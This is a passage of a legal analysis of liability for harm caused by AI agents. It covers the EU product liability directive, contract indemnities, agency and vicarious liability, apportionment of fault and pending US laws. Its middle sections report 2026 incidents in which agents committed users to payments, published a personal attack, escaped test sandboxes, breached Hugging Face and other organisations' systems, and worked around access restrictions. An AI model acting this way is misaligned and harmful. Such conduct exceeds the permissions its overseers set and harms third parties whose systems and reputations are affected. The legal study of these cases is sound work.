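The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. For almost a year after the directive takes effect, victims therefore won't be able to use a breach of these duties to establish a presumption of defect. After that, a breach of Article 26 could also help show that a deployer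 was careless, depending on national law.

### What contracts can shift

Businesses can decide by contract who ultimately bears a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a liability cap limits how much one party can claim from the other. Because of the directive, the law firm Reed Smith advises companies throughout the supply chain to review their indemnities and insurance.

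Suppose the landlord's contract requires the landlord to indemnify the developer for any accident that happens with the confirmations off, and caps the developer's liability to the landlord at a year's fees of 600 euros. If the tenant wins 100,000 euros from the developer, the developer can claim that sum from the landlord, but bears the loss if the landlord is bankrupt. If the tenant instead wins the whole amount from the landlord, the cap could limit the landlord's recovery from the developer to 600 euros. Courts may refuse to enforce such terms if national law treats them as unfair, especially in a standard contract that the landlord could not negotiate.

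The directive expressly allows one such agreement, in which a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product waives its right to recover from that company if the software is defective. Only the supplier's size when it first marketed the software counts, so a start-up keeps the protection even if it later grows large. Without such a waiver, a heating company might demand an indemnity that a ten-person supplier could not pay.

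None of these agreements reduces what the tenant can claim, because the tenant did not sign the contract between the landlord and the developer, and a contract does not normally take away the rights of someone who did not sign it. Article 15 matters more when the injured person did sign something. A landlord who lives in the building and is hurt there can claim from the developer despite the cap. A lease clause under which tenants accept the risks of automated heating would not protect the developer either. The 1998 Restatement has a similar rule for new products that injure people, so an American developer could not use such a clause to defeat a product liability claim.

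## Who is liable when an agent does what nobody asked?

The landlord in the heating case had asked for lower bills, but sometimes an agent takes a step that nobody requested and that is hard to describe as either a defect or a misuse. Sometimes there is no customer, because the developer was running the agent. In these cases, the victim may have to rely on negligence law or on agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf.

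### Two agents that exceeded their instructions

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least to meet people there. Yao recounts the story from a March 2026 New York Times report. Overnight, the agent contacted people involved in the forum and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. When Heyneman woke up, it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

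In February 2026 a software maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution wasn't accepted. The agent's operator had reportedly let it look for bugs, propose fixes, reply to comments and write a blog. The operator gave it minimal instructions and didn't read the post before it appeared.

Product liability would help neither man much, because Heyneman lost only money and Shambaugh's complaint is about his reputation. What went wrong in Davos is also unclear. Heyneman wanted an agent that would approach strangers and negotiate, so that behaviour was neither a malfunction nor a misuse. He could argue that the agent should have asked before committing him to a five-figure sum. But his immediate dispute was with the organisers, and would depend on contract law and on whether he had let the agent appear to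 have authority to sign.

### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data and credentials. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this. To measure what the model could do, OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI described the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

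Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days later.

The announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left a connection open. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while an older model reached the same conclusion and continued.

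In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less serious cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

### Why product liability fits these incidents badly

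American strict liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI had done neither with its research model. It is also unclear what the defect would be. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the model's safeguards, as a carmaker might remove parts from a test car, and relied on the test environment to keep other people safe. The environment failed, but OpenAI had not sold it to anyone either.

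OpenAI built the agents, chose their task, set their permissions and supervised them without an outside deployer, so it can't blame a customer for misusing them or ignoring its instructions. Anthropic's position is slightly different because a contractor helped to run its tests. Anthropic says in its report that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't determine how a court would treat the contractor.

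The EU directive can treat a business that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer. It is arguable whether an internal test counts as putting the product into service. Either way, Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive, because only human beings can.

### The suits that followed

Three suits over the incidents seek to change how developers behave, and none seeks damages for a hacked organisation.

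Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit alleges unfair business practices and violations of California's computer crime law, and seeks an injunction (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST had to show that it had itself been injured, and relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). LASST's founder called Hugging Face the obvious potential plaintiff but said the company wasn't acting. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

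California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that its practices are a public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole, and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change them and give up any profits they generated. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

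The advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organisations have also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists further incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

These cases could produce useful evidence, but a court could resolve all three without deciding what a developer owes someone injured by its test.

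### Negligence, or strict liability for dangerous activities

An injured person would probably start with a negligence claim, and much of the evidence for it is in OpenAI's own account. An internal team noticed prohibited internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that team's observation was, and cybersecurity tests soon resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

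The parties also disagree about supervision. The state says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that it then traced the activity and notified Hugging Face. Even on OpenAI's account, the alarm came more than a week after the agents started using Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI may not persuade a jury by arguing that nobody had seen agents behave like this before. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. AI companies have also spent years warning the public about their technology. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect claimants' lawyers to read those warnings to juries, but add that the companies can cite the same statements to show they took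 the danger seriously.

The case would be harder if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution and the agent had still escaped. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

The law already has a rule for some risks of that kind. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the English courts held him liable even though he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives. Under the current Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Whoever carries on the activity is liable for harm that results from that risk, whether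 or not they sold anything. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that courts should apply this rule to training and deploying some advanced AI systems.

Testing powerful models for their hacking ability is uncommon enough to meet one condition for strict liability. It is less clear that the risk remains high when everyone takes care, which is another condition. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, such as checking the internet connections before the tests began. If ordinary checks would have prevented the harm, negligence law is enough. If the companies that Public Citizen is suing insist that nobody can reliably control these models, they strengthen the case for strict liability.

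The rule also requires physical harm, and stealing credentials isn't physical harm. The rule would be much easier to apply if an escaped agent had shut down a hospital's heating. It wouldn't cover the landlord, because letting software run a boiler is neither rare nor especially dangerous when the owner fits a thermostat.

### Careless deployers

A deployer can be negligent even if the agent has no defect, just as someone who lends a car in good condition to a drunk friend can be liable for the crash. The deployer may have been careless in choosing the wrong agent for the job, giving it too much power or failing to supervise it.

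A deployer can choose badly by buying an unreliable agent or by buying one unsuited to the job. An agent that writes excellent software may be a poor choice for controlling a building's heating, and a deployer would have trouble explaining why it never tested the agent on that job. Similarly, under the law on hiring, an employer can be liable for giving someone a dangerous job without checking whether they could do it.

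Permissions matter most in the two cases of early 2026. Shambaugh's strongest argument against the operator would be that nobody should let an agent publish statements about named people without reading them first. Heyneman's agent needed permission to send messages, but not to commit him to a payment.

Supervision includes what a deployer does after the first sign of trouble. A deployer who reads an agent's insulting draft on Monday and leaves the agent free to publish on Tuesday is much more clearly at fault than one who had no warning. But a deployer shouldn't benefit from deciding not to look. If a reasonable person would have checked the agent's work, the deployer's ignorance is part of the carelessness.

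The claimant still has to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable and that better supervision would have prevented it. A small business that deploys an agent may not have known that it could behave in a certain way, even though the developer had seen it do so in tests. In that case, only the developer may have been careless, even though the business was using the agent.

### What *Moffatt* and *Mobley* decided

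Lawyers often cite two cases for the idea that a business is responsible for its AI agents. Both have narrower legal grounds.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

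In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, that it had breached this duty, and that he had reasonably relied on what the chatbot wrote. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

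The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its own misleading words and its own failure to check them, not for the chatbot as if it were an employee. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, though this one is still useful against a company that blames its software. But the tenant couldn't bring the same claim, because the tenant never relied on anything the agent wrote.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied without success for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his main claims continue, because federal employment discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. If employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants,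 as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent.

The "agent" in that ruling is Workday, the company, not its software. *Mobley* therefore extends responsibility to a supplier that takes over a customer's task, but does not decide whether a customer is liable for what an AI agent does. The judge dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally, leaving the claim that its tools put protected groups at a disadvantage, which doesn't require intent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, without deciding whether the tools were discriminatory.

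The ruling also depends on the wording of those laws. Ordinary accident law has no equivalent definition, so it wouldn't make a developer liable merely because the landlord used its software to do a caretaker's job.

### Is an agent like an employee?

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. The usual reasons for this rule apply fairly well to AI agents. The deployer profits from the agent's work, can change how the agent behaves and is better able to insure against harm than a stranger whom the agent injures. Without a similar rule for agents, a business could reduce its liability by replacing an employee with software.

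American agency law doesn't currently treat software as an agent. A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", like any other tool. Vicarious liability also requires the employee to have committed a wrong. A program owes nobody a duty of care, so a court would have to ask whether its conduct would have been negligent in a human.

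The rule on employees who leave their task is harder to transfer to AI agents. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), a cart ran over a pedestrian, and the owner claimed that his servant had driven out of his way to visit a friend. The judge explained that a master is liable if the servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own", a distinction lawyers have used ever since.

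An AI agent has no private ends, so if a frolic requires them, agents never go on one and the deployer is always liable. If any serious departure from the task counts as a frolic, the deployer escapes liability when its agent behaves most alarmingly. This second reading would produce an odd result in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic later called its models' conduct misaligned but found that they never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, so Anthropic would be liable. Some of OpenAI's agents dropped their own tasks and began gathering access for other agents, so OpenAI might not be.

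Some American courts use a better test, which is whether the harm was a typical risk of the business. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor returned drunk at night to his ship in a dry dock and turned wheels on the dock wall, which opened valves and let in water. The flooding damaged the ship and the dock. The sailor was not serving the government's interests, but an appeals court still held the government liable because it was foreseeable that sailors crossing the dock might damage it.

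By the same reasoning, a deployer would be liable for an agent that strays from its task, because straying is a typical risk of using agents. This would protect victims well, but it could make a family with a household agent liable for behaviour that even the developer failed to predict. Limiting the rule to businesses would be reasonable, and is roughly how the law on employers works in practice.

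Germany's employer rule is less strict. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer can avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. If that rule were applied to agents by analogy, liability would still depend on carelessness, but the deployer would have to prove that it had been careful. That seems a good compromise, since the deployer has the records of how it set the agent up.

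### Yao's proposal: who planned the harmful step?

Yao would have courts classify the step that caused the harm, using the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and the agent's intermediate steps. The court would first look for a goal that a person had set. It would then check whether a chain of recorded steps connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the agent had permission for that step, and whether it took a high-risk step without asking. A step is high-risk if, for example, it is irreversible or affects third parties.

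| Who planned the harmful step | Legal comparison | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| A person controlled each step | An ordinary tool | The developer, if the tool or its warnings were defective |
| A person set the goal and the agent chose the means | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer that left the agent without limits |
| The agent gave advice and a person followed it | A professional relying on a consultant | The person, unless the system concealed how uncertain the advice was |
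| The agent pursued a goal that nobody had given it | An employee on a frolic | The developer, under strict liability |

The Davos sponsorship falls in the second row, because paying was a way of getting Heyneman to the event. A client who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao would therefore look first to whoever let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly authorized the agent to make any payment, he would share the blame.

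The attack on Shambaugh falls into different categories at different stages. The operator set the original goal, but the agent then responded to a rejected contribution with a personal attack, which it published without review. Yao would hold the operator responsible for the freedom it knowingly gave the agent and for any warnings it ignored, while a developer or deployer that allowed such posts without review could bear the main liability.

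This proposal's best feature is its focus on evidence that a court can examine. It would also discourage companies from keeping poor records, because Yao would let courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled them.

The comparison with contractors is weaker. A victim who can't sue the client can normally sue the contractor, who may well be insured, but an AI agent owns nothing. The rule could also reward deployers for giving less direction. A landlord who specified each boiler setting would look like an employer, while one who asked only for lower bills would look like a client who left the method to the contractor. Yao partly avoids this by increasing the share of liability for users who knowingly give up control, but many users will never have thought about how much control they are giving up.

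A log may also fail to show which row applies. Almost any harmful step can look like a means to some goal if the goal is described broadly enough, and the steps an agent records may not be what produced its behaviour. In the last row, Yao infers a design defect from the lack of any mechanism to keep the agent on its task, but many American courts would still require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

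Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that the companies most likely to be sued control the logs. The framework also helps little with the Hugging Face incident, because its main purpose is to separate the user's responsibility from the developer's, and OpenAI was both user and developer.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Some laws make liability depend on what a person knew or intended. If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, for example, he would have to prove that whoever published the attack knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The operator hadn't read it, and an AI agent doesn't know anything in the sense that defamation law requires. The operator could therefore be harder to hold liable than someone who had written the same words themselves.

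In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin regard AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions of their own. They propose judging what such programs do by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presuming that the programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The people and companies behind a program, rather than the program itself, would be responsible for meeting the standard.

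This is a good answer to a business that replaces a human with software and then claims that nobody had the necessary state of mind. It is also easier to apply than Yao's framework, because a judge can assess the published attack without working out how the agent came to write it.

However, an objective standard for the agent doesn't determine who should pay when, for example, a developer and an operator could both have reduced the risk. The standard also needs a point of comparison. A careful human is a natural one for running a boiler, but an agent may make errors that no human would make while avoiding many that humans make every day.

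A stronger objection to presuming intent is that legislatures often require knowledge to spare people who were merely careless, particularly in criminal law. LASST's suit faces this requirement because California's computer crime law covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. LASST alleges that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. If a court presumed knowledge from what was foreseeable, running a careless test could become a crime. Objective standards are much easier to defend in a claim for compensation.

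### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. It bars them from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (wording quoted in Bot Mutiny). LASST cites the law to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents.

The law doesn't make anyone liable, though. A claimant still has to establish a legal ground such as negligence or a defective product, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law therefore doesn't create vicarious liability for agents or determine whether the developer or the deployer is liable. It also wouldn't satisfy the computer crime law's knowledge requirement.

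OpenAI cannot argue that it is free of liability because its agents acted on their own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what they did. A judge will sometimes have to decide whether the second argument is just the first in different words, and one sensible way is to look at what the defendant's evidence shows. Test results that showed no sign of the danger bear on whether the harm was foreseeable, while evidence that no human gave the order shows only that the agent acted autonomously.

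### The landlord's own duties

The landlord in the heating case couldn't use that excuse in California, because the law covers people who use AI as well as those who build it. The tenant would still have to prove that the landlord was careless, which shouldn't be difficult.

The landlord chose a general-purpose agent for a job that people's health depended on, and nothing suggests that anyone tested it on the boilers first. For that job, the agent needed permission to turn the heating down, but not to turn it off. Nobody was watching it on a freezing night.

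The landlord still didn't have to take every possible precaution. Suppose again that leaving the agent in sole charge creates an expected loss of 200 euros a winter. Confirming only the commands that shut off a boiler might cost 10 euros of the landlord's time, and a separate thermostat costs 50, so a landlord who does neither is negligent. Sending a caretaker round on 15 freezing nights at 20 euros a visit would cost 300 euros, more than the expected loss. A jury would probably not expect those visits, and certainly not if the landlord had installed the thermostat.

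If courts came to treat agents like employees, the tenant wouldn't need this comparison. A human caretaker who shut off the heating in a hard frost to save money would be careless, but would still be doing the landlord's work and not on a frolic of their own. The landlord would therefore have to pay if an agent did the same, however carefully the landlord had chosen and supervised it.

The landlord should not be able to claim the protection of a client who hires a contractor, even though shutting off the boilers was a means to the landlord's goal under Yao's framework. The landlord was also the deployer who removed the confirmations, and the law in many places doesn't let landlords escape their duty to keep homes habitable by hiring someone else. How much the landlord knew when turning off the confirmations would still affect the developer's share of the blame, but the tenant could recover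 from the landlord without proving any defect in the agent.

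## How is the loss divided when developer and deployer are both liable?

If the tenant proves both that the agent was defective and that the landlord was careless, a court has to divide the loss between the developer and the landlord. It also has to decide who bears the shortfall if one of them can't pay. American states disagree mainly about the shortfall. The EU directive puts most of that risk on the developer.

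Suppose the tenant was slightly careless too, because they noticed the radiators were cold and went to bed without calling anyone. A jury puts 60 percent of the fault on the landlord, 30 percent on the developer and 10 percent on the tenant. The loss is still 100,000 euros.

### The tenant's own share

Under comparative fault, the rule in most American states, the tenant's 10 percent share of the fault comes off the award, leaving at most 90,000 euros. A few states, including Maryland, keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1 percent at fault gets nothing. In Maryland, the tenant's claim against the landlord would fail because of one evening's inattention, but the claim against the developer could survive, since the state doesn't apply contributory negligence to strict product liability.

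Many states reduce the award in proportion to the victim's share of the blame and deny it entirely above a set threshold. Under a 50 percent bar, a victim who is exactly half to blame gets nothing. Under a 51 percent bar, the same victim gets half. An even split is a natural verdict for jurors who can't decide, so the choice of bar could change the award on a 100,000 euro loss by 50,000 euros.

The percentages are less exact than they look, because under strict liability jurors may have to compare a flaw in a product with a lapse by a person. The Supreme Court of California allowed this comparison in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), although dissenting judges thought that jurors couldn't make it sensibly. The comparison is easier with a design defect, because jurors can compare the precautions each party left out, such as the developer's lock on dangerous actions and the landlord's thermostat.

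### When one of them can't pay

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the tenant collects 30,000 euros from the developer and 60,000 from the landlord. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the whole 90,000 from either one. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the other, which is called contribution. If the developer paid the full 90,000 euros, it could claim 60,000 from the landlord, unless an indemnity in their contract changed the result.

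If both defendants can pay, each one's final share is the same under several liability as under joint and several liability. If the landlord is bankrupt, several liability gives the tenant only 30,000 euros from the developer, and the tenant bears the remaining 60,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the tenant the full 90,000 and is left with a worthless claim against the landlord.

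Under joint and several liability, a defendant with a small share of the fault can owe most of the damages. On a ride at Walt Disney World, a man drove his car into his fiancée's and injured her. The jury put 85 percent of the fault on him, 14 percent on her and 1 percent on Disney. In 1987 the Florida Supreme Court held Disney liable for 86 percent of the damages, covering the man's share as well as its own. Florida later abolished joint and several liability in most negligence cases, and in *Benavides* Tesla owed only a third of the compensation, matching its share of the fault.

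The usual defence of the rule is that somebody has to bear the bankrupt party's share, and a wrongdoer should do so before the victim. This is convincing in the heating case, where the developer is three times as much to blame as the tenant, but hard to accept in the Disney case, where the victim was fourteen times as much to blame as the company.

Some states therefore also set a threshold for joint liability. Texas makes a defendant jointly liable only if it bears more than 50 percent of the fault. In the heating example, this rule would protect the developer but not the landlord, who would owe the full 90,000 euros if the developer went bankrupt. A developer would rarely have to pay its customers' share if they are usually more careless than it is.

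Another solution is to divide the unpaid share among everyone else who was at fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), two solvent defendants were 10 and 40 percent at fault. A California appeals court divided the other 50 percent between them in the same proportion, so they owed 20 and 80 percent. Some states include the victim in this division. Under that rule, the developer and the tenant would split the landlord's 60,000 euros three to one, and the tenant would collect 75,000. This seems the fairest rule because it spreads the risk of bankruptcy according to fault.

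The table shows how much the tenant collects, in euros. The last row shows the amount if a European court deducts 10 percent for the tenant's carelessness.

| Rule | Both can pay | Landlord bankrupt | Developer bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 90,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Joint liability only above 50 percent of the fault | 90,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
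| Several liability, with unpaid shares divided by fault | 90,000 | 75,000 | About 85,700 |
| The directive | 90,000 | 90,000 | Depends on national law |

### Articles 12 to 14 of the directive

Under Article 12 of the European Union's directive, businesses liable under the directive for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. This would cover an agent builder and the maker of a defective model inside its agent, but probably not the landlord, whose liability comes from national law.

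The tenant loses little by that, because under Article 13(1) the developer cannot deduct the landlord's 60 percent, even if the landlord cannot pay. The effect is much the same as joint liability.

The tenant's own carelessness can still reduce the compensation, and under Article 13(2) so can the fault of anyone for whom the tenant is responsible. If the tenant's young son had propped a window open, the developer might be able to rely on that too. The article contains no threshold or formula, so courts in two countries could deduct different amounts for the same mistake.

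A developer that has paid the tenant can try to recover some of the money. Article 14 lets it pursue, under national law, other businesses that are liable under the directive. The landlord isn't one of those businesses, but Article 13 leaves national rules on contribution in place, and the developer could use them to claim the landlord's 60,000 euros.

If the developer is bankrupt, the tenant has to rely on the landlord. German law makes wrongdoers who cause the same harm jointly liable, so a tenant in Germany could still hope to collect the full award from the landlord. If nobody liable can pay, Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through a scheme for the sector, preferably without public money.

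All of this assumes that the agent was defective. If it wasn't, and the developer wasn't careless, the developer owes nothing in America or in Europe. A jury would then have to divide the whole loss, including the developer's former 30 percent, between the landlord and the tenant. If it kept their ratio at six to one, the tenant's share would rise from 10 percent to about 14. The tenant would collect roughly 86,000 euros, or nothing if the landlord were bankrupt.

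### Jurors who blame the AI

Jurors may not keep such ratios when a party drops out. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested this for the AI system itself, which can never appear on a verdict form. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: a scam with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that put someone in hospital, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data.

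The last of these is closest to an accident involving an AI agent. A restaurant owner gives an AI system the password to a server he shares with a neighbour and asks it to fix his slow website. Without asking, the system deletes old records to free up space. Most of the records belong to the neighbour, who loses $100,000.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user who had instructed the AI, the company behind it and the AI system. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI system isn't a legal person, and they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law converts percentages of fault into money and could watch a calculator as they gave their final answers.

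Thirty-six percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so in 37 percent of verdicts on the deleted data and 40 percent of those on the manuscript, but in only 16 percent on the voice scam and 10 percent on the diet. The researchers had written the last two cases so that the company did not cause the harm. People therefore blamed the AI mostly in cases where the company had helped cause the harm. One participant assigned 65 percent of the fault to the AI and none to the company, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

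When the AI was removed from the division of blame, its share often went to the victim or the user. The researchers estimate that this happened in 27 to 73 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on which of two definitions is used. Three participants who began with the same division illustrate the two definitions.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
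| All three at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another raised everyone in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| The third moved blame to the people | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The 73 percent counts every verdict in which the victim or user took on more than a trivial part of the AI's share, including proportional increases like the second participant's. It indicates a problem only if the company should have taken on the AI's entire share. The 27 percent counts only verdicts like the third participant's, in which the victim or user received more than a proportional increase. It is better evidence that jurors shift blame disproportionately onto the people involved, though it rests on just 26 verdicts.

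Learning about the money changed few answers. The researchers had wondered whether jurors would adjust their percentages to get a victim past one of the legal thresholds. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without thresholds. Participants whose verdicts crossed one tended to justify the change with a new argument about the facts. One raised the company's share from 10 percent to exactly 51 percent, the point at which it became liable for everything, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the story.

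Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. If jurors shift blame from the AI to a user with no money, the victim could still collect from a careless company. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which otherwise generally limit defendants in negligence cases to their own shares, keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution. They accept that the change could burden small AI companies. Joint liability also wouldn't help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in about a quarter of the verdicts that had blamed the AI.

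The experiment supports the proposal only loosely. Participants had at least a bachelor's degree, decided alone and heard no lawyers. All of them had to remove the AI in the second phase, so some changes may have been second thoughts they would have had anyway. There could also be more manipulation than the few crossings suggest, because the data are compatible with an effect of up to 15 percentage points for the rule that makes a majority-fault defendant liable for everything.

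The experiment combined developer and deployer in one company, which is a bigger problem when applying it to a dispute between a developer and a landlord. The researchers reply that two corporations can divide the loss by contract. That is reasonable for Microsoft and OpenAI, but less so for a landlord who clicked "accept" on standard terms. A contract also doesn't determine how jurors assign blame.

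Combining them also hides a conflict between the two reasons the researchers discuss for giving the company the AI's share. They compare the AI to an employee, whose fault passes to the employer, and to a product, whose maker pays for its defects. When the developer and deployer are separate, these comparisons assign the AI's share to different defendants. Suppose jurors first gave the heating agent 20 percent of the fault, the developer 24, the landlord 48 and the tenant 8. If the agent is like a product, the developer bears 44 percent. If it is like an employee, the landlord bears 68 percent, which in Texas would make the landlord liable for the developer's share as well.

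Courts do add shares in this way for human employees. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two shares, which took the employer past the state's 60 percent threshold for joint liability.

### Colorado's relative-fault rule

Nguyen and colleagues report that a May 2026 Colorado law will have courts divide fault among developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. The law applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. It replaced the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

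A deployer therefore pays for its own part in the discrimination. An employer might be at fault for choosing criteria that screened out older applicants, and the developer for training its system on biased records. Such a rule gives each company a reason to fix what it controls, and neither pays for the other's mistakes. But a rejected applicant, who can't see how either company operates, may need to sue both and could lose part of the award if one is bankrupt. The rule wouldn't help the tenant, whose injury has nothing to do with discrimination.

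### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would place liability first on the developer. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and in June 2026 it was still in the Judiciary Committee, with five sponsors, according to BillTrack50. U.S. Congress' *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025) would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, and broken promises about the product. The developer would also be liable for defects that make the product unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken all possible care.

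A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and the misuse caused the harm. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the suit on request if the developer was a party and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place.

The landlord's decision to turn off the confirmations looks like intentional misuse. But a use the developer intended can't be misuse under the bill, and the landlord would argue that a developer that supplies a switch intends customers to use it. If that argument succeeded, the landlord could leave the suit even though he was careless. The tenant might still sue him for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

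The bill is also unclear about liability when both are at fault. Each could be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Those terms conflict, because under joint liability a defendant may have to pay more than its portion. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* omits the limit to each person's portion from its summary. The developer could owe the tenant 30,000 euros if the limit applies and 90,000 if it doesn't.

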